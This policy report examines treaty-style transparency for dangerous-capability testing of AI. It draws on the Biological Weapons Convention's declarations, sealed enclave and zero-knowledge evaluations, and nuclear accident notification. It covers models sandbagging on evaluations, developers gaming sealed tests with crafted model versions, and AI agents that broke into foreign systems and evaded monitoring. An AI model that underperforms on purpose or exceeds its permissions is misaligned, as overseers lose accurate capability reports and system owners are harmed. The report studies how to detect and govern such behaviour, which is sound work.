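The convention took effect in 1975, and 189 states have joined it. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), it was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. They may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as developing a vaccine, but only in types and quantities that fit those purposes.

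A visitor who found a tank for growing bacteria would have to ask what it was for, and the Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors to do this. An international organisation carries out the treaty on chemical weapons, but the convention has only a support unit, which members agreed in 2022 to enlarge from three people to four. A state that suspects another of breaking the convention can consult that state or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation.

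In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a weapons plant, the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty offered no routine way to find out. The dispute gave members reason to want more from the treaty, and at their 1986 conference they agreed to exchange information every year to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts drew up the first forms in 1987. In 1991 members added defence programmes, past weapons programmes, laws and vaccine plants to the declarations.

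Negotiators then tried to write a binding protocol for checking compliance, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The yearly declarations remain the convention's only formal transparency measure.

### The forms

Each member state should send its declaration to the Convention's Implementation Support Unit by 15 April, covering the previous calendar year. It can make the declaration public or restrict it to other member states.

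| Form | Subject | What a state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Cover sheet | Whether it has anything to declare, or anything new, on each form |
| A, part 1 | Laboratories | The most secure laboratories for dangerous microbes, with their location, size, funding and general line of work |
| A, part 2 | Defence programmes | The aims, funding and main facilities of research on defence against biological weapons |
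| B | Disease outbreaks | Outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | Publications | How it encourages scientists to publish their results |
| E | Laws | Its rules against biological weapons, and on exports, imports and laboratory safety |
| F | Past programmes | Offensive and defensive work since 1946 |
| G | Vaccine plants | Plants that make vaccines for people |

Most of the declarations cover things that could hide a weapons programme or show signs of one. An unusual outbreak may point to an accident, as at Sverdlovsk. A vaccine plant has equipment and staff that could also produce a weapon. If a laboratory suddenly stops publishing, other states have reason to ask why. The declared laws show whether a state has made the ban binding on its own citizens, as the treaty requires. States removed Form D, on contacts between scientists, when they last revised the forms in 2011.

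### Defence work without the weak points

Form A, part 2 is the closest match to AI testing because it covers defence laboratories, which study what an attacker could do. A full account of their findings would show an enemy which vaccines fail and which detectors miss an attack.

The form covers a state's biological defence programme but not its results, so the state can describe the programme without revealing weaknesses it has found. The state gives the programme's aims, its budget and the share of work that it contracts out. For each main facility, it adds the location, floor space, number of staff, kinds of microbe studied and published papers. If a laboratory found that the army's masks leak, the return might mention research on physical protection, 40 staff and 600 square metres of laboratory, but not the leak. Another government would learn that the laboratory exists and roughly how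 large it is, and if the laboratory had doubled in size, could ask why.

States can also prepare two versions. In 2023 Belgium and the United States each filed a public return and a restricted one.

The weakness of this approach is that defensive and offensive work can look alike from outside. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant and a copy of a Soviet bomblet to learn what an enemy could do. The US government called the projects defensive but had not listed them in its yearly declarations. If officials can omit any project they consider too sensitive, they will leave out the ones most likely to alarm other states.

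### Who files and who reads

After decades of poor participation, more than half of the members submitted declarations for the first time in 2021. Members submitted 106 declarations in 2023, according to Richard Guthrie's meeting report *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025), and a record 113 in 2024, or about 60% of members. The latest count for 2025, taken on 12 September, was 108, and the convention's support unit expected the year's total to exceed the record.

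In August 2025, Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's Implementation Support Unit, told members that only 67 states had met that year's April deadline, up from 39 in 2020 (United Nations, 2025, machine transcript). Over the same period, the number of states that had never filed a declaration fell from 62 to 35. Feakes credited the growth largely to training funded by voluntary donations, and warned that the gains could reverse if the money stopped.

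Lateness carries no penalty. The unit's instructions, *How to submit*, tell states that a late return is much better than none.

About 35% of the returns filed by August 2025 were open to the public. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, counts 31 public returns out of 104 for 2023, excluding duplicate versions. Outside researchers, who might have the time to compare returns, therefore can't see most of them.

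Governments can read all of each other's declarations but seldom do. At a workshop in late 2024, the convention's Implementation Support Unit polled about 60 of the officials who handle their countries' declarations. Only 7% regularly read other states' declarations, 34% sometimes did, 30% hardly ever did and 29% never did. The sample was small, but these officials have the most reason to be interested, so readership across governments as a whole is unlikely to be higher. In the same poll, 77% saw value in members discussing the declarations together, which they don't do now.

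There is less evidence on the quality of the returns than on their number. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, and concluded that the system had not meaningfully increased confidence that states comply. They cite doubts about whether returns are complete and accurate, and point out that no one at the convention is assigned to analyse them. The unit publishes statistics on how many returns arrive. It has also noticed that states answer the cover sheet in different ways, so "nothing to declare" may mean different things in different returns.

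Some of the gaps have innocent causes. Officials told the unit that they often had no legal authority to make other ministries answer their questions. A third of those polled said a return took more than two weeks to prepare.

### Does openness reassure or give cover?

Defenders of the returns make modest claims for them. Feakes reminded members that the returns were not designed for judging compliance. Guthrie adds that filling in the forms benefits the government itself, because it has to find out what its own laboratories are doing, and ministries that rarely speak to one another have to share information.

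The argument against relying on these declarations is that a state can submit them regularly while hiding a weapons programme. Russia told the August 2025 meeting that it had taken part every year since the exchange began in 1987. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin's government acknowledged that the Soviet Union had kept up an offensive programme in breach of the treaty. For the first several years, one of the most regular participants was therefore also the treaty's worst violator. The declarations did not expose the programme, and defectors did much more to reveal it.

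A declaration may also fail to reassure a government that does not want to be reassured. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both denied. Russia used both of the treaty's procedures, consultation and a request to the Security Council, and the council declined to investigate. Russia still wants a new form for military biological work that states carry out in other countries. It says states leave this work out of their declarations, and that gap is real, whatever Russia's motive for pointing it out.

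Iran and Russia argue that only a legally binding system of checks would be enough, and some members regard voluntary openness as a distraction from building one. Switzerland replied in August 2025 that the two reinforce each other, because states could later turn some of the forms into binding declarations for inspectors to check. The Swiss position is more practical, since there has been no prospect of a binding system since 2001. But the Soviet case supports the critics in one respect, because it shows that returns should never count as evidence that a state is complying. Their use is as a record that a state can later be caught contradicting.

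### The working group in 2026

In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including its yearly declarations and its means of checking compliance. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block the whole package of measures. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure when they met in December 2025. They closed the meeting on the day it opened, after objections from Russia.

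The working group has made more progress. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a February session at which delegates couldn't agree whether to list past proposals for changing the declaration forms, but agreed that the next full conference, in 2027, should create a new group on compliance and verification. At the August session, Peru led small-group talks on the declarations. On 21 August, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider Peru's compromise, and delegates accepted an updated text that afternoon.

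By then they had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). If they fail to agree on the full report, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted. The remaining disputes included export restrictions, funding, the powers of the annual meeting and what compliance checks should cover. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

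The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and that AI was making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

### A draft declaration for AI testing

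Governments could exchange similar declarations about their dangerous capability evaluations. A 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed several confidence-building measures for AI, including sharing evaluations, and since 2025 the OECD has collected voluntary reports from AI companies on how they manage risk. The form below, for governments to fill in, was written for this report. The right-hand column shows a declaration from Varland, an invented state with a small AI institute and one large developer.

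| Item | What a state reports | Varland's return for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contact point | The office that answers questions, and how fast | AI Testing Office, Ministry of Industry; 30 days |
| 2. Testing bodies | Names, staff numbers, and whether their work is classified | AI Testing Office, 45 staff, mostly public; Signals Bureau, number of staff withheld, classified |
| 3. Tests run | Number of models tested in each domain, and how many before release | Cyber: 9, of which 2 before release. Biology: 4, none before release. Autonomy: 3, none before release |
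| 4. Thresholds | The wording of each threshold, and any change during the year | Cyber: takes over a small, undefended network without human help in at least 1 of 10 attempts. Biology: novices write clearly better plans with the model than with the internet alone. Autonomy: none set |
| 5. Verdicts | Crossed, not crossed or unclear, naming only models on sale | Cyber: 3 crossed, 3 not crossed, 1 unclear. Biology: 3 not crossed, 1 unclear |
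| 6. Withheld | Number of verdicts left out, and the reason | 2 in cyber, both on unreleased models, at the developer's request |
| 7. Known limits | Reasons why a verdict may be too low | 4 of the 9 models in cyber tested only with safeguards on |
| 8. Testing accidents | Any harm or near miss outside the test | One agent reached an outside website; no damage |
| 9. Laws | Whether the state can demand a model, and whom it may tell | No power to demand; may tell other governments with the developer's consent |

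The return leaves out tasks, prompts, computing budgets, scores and transcripts. Verdicts on biology cover the whole domain, not specific pathogens. Item 5 needs "unclear" as an option because testers often can't rule out a danger, as OpenAI couldn't with Astra. Without that option, an official would have to report an uncertain result as a yes or a no.

A health ministry in Nairobi could learn from this which three models on sale can break into small networks, and whom to write to. Varland's allies might be more interested in item 7, since the three cyber verdicts of "not crossed" could all come from models tested with their safeguards on. They might also notice that Varland tests for autonomy but has set no threshold for it.

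The choice of members would matter as much as the form. The ten members of the Network already share vocabulary and could start within a year, but China isn't one of them. The BWC includes China, Russia, Iran and the United States, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has filed a return covering its defence research every year since 1989. So rivals will exchange this kind of information when it reveals little. But the BWC's 189 member states decide by consensus and have not changed their forms since 2011, while a list of AI tests would need revising every year or two. It would be better to start with the Network and invite other countries to file without joining.

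### Late and empty returns

Under the convention's timetable, Varland would not have to report a finding from January 2026 until 15 April 2027, 15 months later. Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, so by then an equally capable model could have been available for anyone to download for 8 to 11 months. A yearly return would therefore come too late to serve as a warning.

The remedy is to split the form. A state could report contact points, testing bodies, thresholds and laws once a year, since these change slowly. It could send its verdict on each model within two weeks of release, when the developer has less reason to object. An urgent finding about an unreleased model would still have to go through intelligence channels or directly to the people at risk.

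Empty returns are harder to fix. Most countries test no AI models and can honestly say so in a minute, but a state that does test could send the same answer. Item 6 helps a little because it makes officials choose between admitting that they have withheld something and lying about it. The number of withheld verdicts can also reveal sensitive information. A reader who knows that Varland has only one large developer can guess whose unreleased models caused concern, or at least were tested. Varland could reduce that risk by reporting withheld verdicts as a single total for all domains.

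The official who fills in the form also needs the power to get answers from other parts of government. The BWC's contact officials struggle to get facts from other ministries. Varland's AI Testing Office would have a similar problem, because it is in the industry ministry and can't make the Signals Bureau reply. Without an instruction from the prime minister, its declaration would cover only the country's public testing.

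Guthrie describes a dilemma over the length of the convention's forms, since shorter ones may bring in more returns with less information, while longer ones may deter states from submitting them. Japan has promoted a compromise in which newcomers start with the forms they can complete and add the rest later. For AI, a new institute could begin with items 1, 2 and 9, which need no test results.

### Returns that nobody questions

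The AI form could be neglected like the BWC returns, which most of the polled officials rarely or never read. But with ten members, there are few enough returns to assign the reading. Each institute could read one other member's return and send at least two written questions, and the answers would go to all ten. The institute reading Varland's return might ask why the biology threshold depends on written plans and not on laboratory work, or how many of the three models reported as "not crossed" for cyber Varland had tested with safeguards on.

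Someone also has to compare the returns from one year to the next. In the BWC talks, Switzerland wanted the support unit to report on the contents of the returns as well as their number. Iran asked that the unit use no outside sources for this. Before the first return arrives, an AI scheme should decide whether its coordinator may use outside sources, because a coordinator who can't compare a state's return with the published tests of the same models will miss the most obvious errors.

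### No check on truth

Varland could leave a model out. More subtly, it could raise its cyber threshold from 1 success in 10 attempts to 9 in 10, which might let all three of its dangerous models pass. Item 4 would show the change to anyone who read it. Varland has a motive, since one of the models may come from its own developer.

Other institutes can test a released model that a government has reported on, which is a check the BWC lacks. If Varland reported that a model didn't cross the threshold but Britain and Singapore both found that it did, Varland would have to explain its method or admit a mistake. That prospect should keep most entries about released models fairly honest, though readers couldn't at first tell a weak test from a dishonest one.

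The check fails for unreleased models because nobody abroad could test them. Readers would have to trust the return unless the state could prove a verdict without revealing the test or the model. Given the reported order to CAISI and the classified American threshold, a return from the United States might consist mostly of item 6.

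## Testing without revealing the test or the model

When a government reports "not crossed" for an unreleased model, other governments have to take its word unless they can test the model themselves. But the developer won't send its model abroad, and a foreign institute won't send the developer its secret questions, because the company could train the model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to keep both the model and the test secret.

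The problem arises only with closed models. Institutes can run open-weight models on their own computers, and CAISI has published an assessment of one, the Chinese model GLM-5.2. For closed models, most governments have to rely on the developer's claims or on classified American assessments. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, notes that these governments want to depend on neither.

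Nuclear weapons experts have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector who watches a state dismantle a warhead has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning how to build one.

### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device between a detector and an inspector. It compares the detector's secret measurement with criteria that both sides agreed on in advance, and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

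In 2007, Britain and Norway began to build a device that could check the contents of a container without revealing the measurements. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a radiation detector wired to a small electronic unit. A green light means the container holds the declared material, and a red light means the material is missing or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes its data. The device worked when the two countries tried it in June 2009 at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. To avoid passing on real secrets, Norway played the nuclear state and Britain the inspectors, and they used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

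Making both sides trust the box is harder. The inspectors worry that the host has altered it, and the host worries that the box secretly stores the measurement. The British and Norwegian engineers built it from ordinary commercial parts in separate modules, so that inspectors could ask the host to swap a module and then take the old one apart.

By 2012 the device could measure plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes trials at Dounreay in Scotland, where the device checked whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes was above an agreed threshold. The engineers then had to improve its accuracy, and were still working out how to interpret a green light when nobody knew what the container held. In a 2010 exercise, the host told the inspectors so little about the building and the containers that they couldn't rule out a faked reading,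 and they left without an inspection plan. A separate US–British exercise showed that inspectors' confidence is easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

Publishing the threshold also helps a host cheat. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the threshold knows exactly how much material it can remove unnoticed.

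### The zero-knowledge warhead test

Their alternative never records the secret. It draws on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace these proofs to work by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s.

Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches, so he trusts that the tenth does too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If Bob counts equal totals, the bags held the same number, but he can't work out that number because he doesn't know how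 many marbles were already in the buckets.

The version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) does the same with neutrons:

1. Both sides accept one warhead as a genuine reference.
2. The host secretly preloads two sets of detectors with the "negative" of the reference warhead's neutron image. If the warhead would add 1,800 counts at one spot, the host preloads 3,200, to bring the total to 5,000.
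3. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the item under test.
4. The host fires neutrons through both. A genuine item brings every detector to about 5,000, and the flat image contains nothing about the design. If someone has removed plutonium, the counts differ and the gap stands out.

The random choice deters the host from cheating. If the host preloaded one set to suit a fake, half the time the inspector would put that set behind the real warhead and see the mismatch. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. In the 2012 simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues later compared real objects this way in an experiment, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

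AI testers can't copy the warhead test directly, because it shows only whether two objects match. They have no reference model, and they want to know whether one model crosses a threshold. Their problem is closer to the British and Norwegian one, and they need a device that both sides trust to reveal only that result.

### A sealed test in seven steps

Suppose Japan's institute has 200 secret questions about attacking computer networks, and the one large developer in Varland, the invented state from the draft declaration, has an unreleased model. The two sides set the threshold at 60% correct. The test could run like this:

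1. **Agree the code.** Both sides read the program that asks the questions, marks the answers and applies the threshold. They fix the computing budget, the tools and the few words that the program may output.
2. **Publish commitments.** A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody can rebuild the file from it. The developer fingerprints its model. Japan fingerprints each question separately, with a random number attached so that nobody can test a guess at the wording, and then fingerprints the whole list.
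3. **Load both into a secure enclave.** This is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory. The chip carries a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks that signature, confirms that the software is the code they agreed on, and only then sends its encrypted file.
4. **Run.** The program confirms that both files match their public fingerprints and asks the questions.
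5. **Release only the verdict.** The program outputs one of the agreed words. The questions, the answers and the score stay inside the enclave.
6. **Sign it.** The chip signs a statement that ties the verdict to the code and the two fingerprints, and the two sides post it in a public log. Other governments can check the signature themselves. Once the statement is in the log, the enclave erases its contents and shuts down.
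7. **Audit a random sample later.** A public lottery result picks 20 questions. Japan shows them to cleared reviewers from a third country, who check the fingerprints and the marking. Japan then retires those questions.

Most of this follows *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The paper adds a last stage, in which the developer also runs its public service in an enclave so that customers can check that the model answering them is the one that passed the test.

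### 130 correct answers out of 200

Suppose the model gets 130 questions right, or 65%. That is above the threshold, but the 200 questions are only a sample of those Japan could have asked. The standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 3.4 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from 58% to 72%. The 60% threshold falls inside that interval, so the verdict should be "unclear". Under this rule, the program should print "crossed" for 134 or more correct answers, "not crossed" for 106 or fewer, and "unclear" otherwise. Japan could narrow the "unclear" range by writing more questions. If the model got 65% of 800 questions right, the interval would run from 62% to 68%, and the verdict would be "crossed".

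Each run also reveals a little about the questions. A verdict with three possible values carries at most 1.6 bits of information, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. An exact score out of 200 carries up to 7.7 bits. If every question had two possible answers, the answer key would contain 200 bits, so the developer would need at least 27 exact scores or 127 verdicts to recover it.

A developer could learn about the test much sooner by submitting a version of the model that refuses every question except those about web browsers. A score of 12 would show that the test has at least 12 questions on browsers, and 20 such runs on different topics could reveal most of what the test covers. This fails if the program releases only verdicts, because every such version comes back as "not crossed". But a developer whose model is right at the threshold can still make small changes and see which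 ones flip the verdict.

Japan should therefore limit the number of runs and replace its questions regularly. The public log should also record each run when it starts, so that nobody can hide an unwelcome verdict. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading company tried 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking and then published the top scorer. On a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest scorer instead.

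### Pilots with enclaves

In 2024 AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried out the idea, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on and running one job took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so most of the time went to paperwork.

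Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built their 2025 prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Their enclave ran only on ordinary processors, so they had to compress the model. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a graphics chip. If a threshold had been set between those scores, the compressed model would have stayed below it even though the full model crossed it.

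Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which removes most of this difficulty. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves, so they have an interest in the method looking practical.

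Google DeepMind ran the first pilot with real secrets on both sides, announced on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, running on a single Nvidia chip. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, brought questions from the consortium MLCommons about subjects such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

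The procedure also lets a developer hide how it runs its model and a tester hide its methods. Each side can black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only approved operations, such as adding numbers, and can't send data out.

The pilot fell short of that plan. Rewriting all of Google's code to use only open components would have taken a great deal of engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the chip's report. AVERI was willing to trust Google that far, but a government testing a foreign company probably wouldn't be. AVERI's staff read and graded the answers themselves, so the pilot hid the questions and the weights but not what the model could do.

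NIST has agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for AI models

With an enclave, both sides have to trust the company that made the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs remove that requirement by relying on mathematics instead. The developer publishes a commitment to its model, runs the model on a question and computes a proof that the committed model gave that answer. The tester can check the proof without seeing the weights.

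These proofs require a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives timings for an existing method, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Model size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave |
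| Enclave on graphics chips (McCann-Sayles and Verma) | About 744 billion | 5–7% slower in ordinary use; 33–38% slower with tools that record the model's internal activity |
| Zero-knowledge proof (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) | 7 billion | 388 seconds to make a proof, 2.4 seconds to check it |

At 388 seconds each, proofs for Japan's 200 questions would take almost 22 hours, which is tolerable. At that speed, it would be impractical to prove the work of an agent that processes tens of millions of tokens. But research is moving quickly. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work by layer and keeps each proof to a few kilobytes, but its published timings are for very small models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed to prove facts about a model's training for sizes up to 13 billion parameters. Developers compute the commitment to a released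 model only once and can reuse it in later audits. At a May 2026 workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described progress that makes real-time proofs for the largest models increasingly plausible in the coming years, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a spot check that needs much less computation. The developer commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, and the tester then asks to see a few of them. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but each check shows the tester a small piece of the model.

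A bigger drawback for secret tests is that this kind of proof hides the model but not the questions, which the developer has to see because it runs the model itself. Such a proof would suit Varland's developer if Japan were willing to discard its questions after one use, or if other governments only wanted to confirm that the model on sale was the one Japan had tested. When both the test and the model must stay secret, enclaves are the only practical choice at present.

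### Elicitation behind a closed door

Testers get the most out of a model by working with it for days, reading its transcripts, rewriting their prompts and repairing faulty tools. The Network's members found the faulty virtual machines in their 2025 cyber exercise by reading transcripts. In a sealed run, the same faults would lower the score and might lead to a verdict of "not crossed", and nobody would know the cause.

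In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the developer can give testers a mock model to practise on. That catches broken code, but a mock doesn't reproduce the real model's behaviour, such as o1's trouble calling tools in the 2024 joint test.

The other remedy is to let the testers work inside the enclave for a week and read everything the model writes. This would keep the weights secret but reveal the model's abilities, so Varland's developer would have to trust Japan with its unreleased model's score. The developer may well accept that, since the weights are worth far more. But the test would then reveal more than a verdict, and Japan's testers would need the same secrecy rules as in any other pre-deployment test.

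The pilots so far have also used written questions and answers. A test like "The Last Ones" would need the whole simulated company network inside the sealed environment and a token budget in the tens of millions.

### Models that hold back

A developer could submit a deliberately weak version of its model. The commitment gives some protection, because other governments can later compare the fingerprint with that of the model on sale. However, developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release, so the fingerprints may differ even when the developer has been honest. The extra training can matter, as it did between the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The simplest rule is that a verdict lapses when the fingerprint changes, and the developer must pay for another run.

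The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Schnabl and colleagues cite work showing that language models can do this. A fingerprint can't detect it, because the model that underperforms in the test is the same file that customers later use.

Testers might catch sandbagging by looking at the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue for outside tests of this kind. In its trial with GLM-5.1, Pour Demain ran an AISI tool inside an enclave to record internal activity, which slowed the run further. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard way to release such signals without the weights, but says that although the hardware is ready, this layer has yet to be built and tested. Even with it, a tester limited to one word of output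 could not report a suspicion unless the agreed code included a fourth verdict, such as "signs of holding back".

### Questions nobody can see

Varland can't object to a badly written question or a wrong answer in the marking key, because it never sees them. The random audit in step 7 catches large problems but can miss small ones. A sample of 20 would miss every faulty question less than 1% of the time if 40 of the 200 were faulty, but 59% of the time if only five were. Five wrongly marked answers are enough to raise the score from 130 to 135, which changes the result from "unclear" to "crossed".

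Japan could reduce the danger by having the reviewers read all 200 questions before the run, under the same secrecy. The reviewers could then publish a short description of the test, listing its subjects, computing budget and known weaknesses. Canada's industry department, ISED, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators give enough information for others to understand and trust a result. A single signed word gives far less information than that, even if the signature is strong.

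### Trusting the chip maker

Anyone who obtained the secret key built into an enclave's chip at the factory could forge the chip's signature and pass off a false verdict as genuine. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the system. Japan might find that reassuring. But Intel, AMD, Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are all American, so a government that is wary of the US government would see the two companies as a single point of failure.

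Mistakes in the surrounding software may be the more likely problem. Meta uses AI to process WhatsApp messages inside AMD and Nvidia enclaves, which are supposed to keep the messages hidden even from Meta. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system and found 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

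Enclaves also give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. The AViD workshop's summary concludes that signed reports from chips in a hostile state's data centre are probably not enough on their own. Japan and Varland could put the machine in a third country that both trust, with seals and cameras like those the British and Norwegian inspectors used.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers. Suppose each maker's enclave has a 2% chance of being broken, independently of the others. With three makers, an attacker would have to break all three enclaves to forge a matching verdict, and the chance of that is less than one in 100,000. But each machine also holds the questions and the model, so the chance that at least one leaks them rises from 2% to almost 6%. Governments that only read the verdict would prefer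 three chips, while Japan and the developer, whose secrets are inside, would prefer one.

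## Autonomy findings and warnings between rival states

A sealed test suits two parties that both want a result and have weeks to prepare. It doesn't help once a model has broken into a computer in another country and only its developer knows, as happened several times in 2026. In one case the affected government was warned twelve weeks later, by an email to a public inbox.

### Why these warnings are easier to write

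Measurements of how long a model can work unaided mostly interest rival states, but a finding that a model oversteps its instructions matters to anyone with a computer on the internet.

Testers can leave almost everything dangerous out of a warning about AI agents exceeding their permissions, which is harder to do in a warning about a software flaw or a pathogen. An official can write that a certain developer's agents entered systems without permission and that owners should check their logs for certain dates, without telling criminals anything useful. The sender should still leave out how a model evaded its monitoring, since owners can check their logs without knowing that.

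Every state is exposed to break-ins by AI agents, whatever its relations with other states. Governments usually judge the risk of a cyber attack by asking who might want to attack them, but the agent that broke into an Australian health portal in June 2026 had no such motive. It was looking for figures on medical spending for a research task, and its target could have been any country that keeps statistics online.

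Rivals also have reason to warn each other because one state could mistake an AI agent's intrusion for the other's espionage. Suppose the same agent had gone looking for Chinese health figures. Officials in Beijing would have found an intruder on a government server, perhaps traced it to an American company, and reasonably suspected American intelligence. A prompt warning from Washington might have been the only way to persuade them otherwise, and it would have been much less convincing if they had already found the intruder themselves.

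### The 1986 nuclear convention

States have faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not notify other governments. Two days later, staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive particles that had not come from their own reactors. Soviet television announced the accident that evening. On 26 September governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect a month later.

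The convention applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state where it happened must then:

1. notify "forthwith" the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), giving the nature, time and exact location of the accident;
2. promptly send whatever it knows about the cause, the amount and make-up of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken;
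3. update this information and answer other governments' questions as far as it reasonably can;
4. keep a contact point that is available at all times.

A state reporting a reactor accident does not have to reveal the reactor's design. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, which made it easier for the nuclear powers to join, but all five recognised nuclear-weapon states said they intended to report those too.

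Countries rate the severity of nuclear events on the IAEA's scale from 0 to 7 so that the public can compare them. No similar scale is in common use for AI, so a ministry that hears of an "AI breach" has to work out whether an agent read a public table or took over a power station.

The convention has no inspectors or penalties. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. French and German experts traced it to the region around the southern Urals, where Russia has a large fuel-reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no country has admitted to the release.

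Radiation sets off instruments in other countries, so a government that hides a nuclear accident has a fair chance of being found out. A break-in by an AI agent may leave traces only in the victim's logs, which might go unread. An AI version of the nuclear notification convention would therefore depend much more on the honesty of whoever ran the agent.

### Hotlines and launch notices

The United States and the Soviet Union built their warning channels while each had missiles aimed at the other. They set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled. In 1971 they promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Under a 1988 agreement, each gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, with the planned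 date, the launch area and the area of impact.

The 1971 promise is the closest precedent for warnings about AI, because it covers events that a government did not order and that its rival might mistake for an attack. The launch notices are a good model for how much to share. They contain three facts, none of which helps the recipient build a missile.

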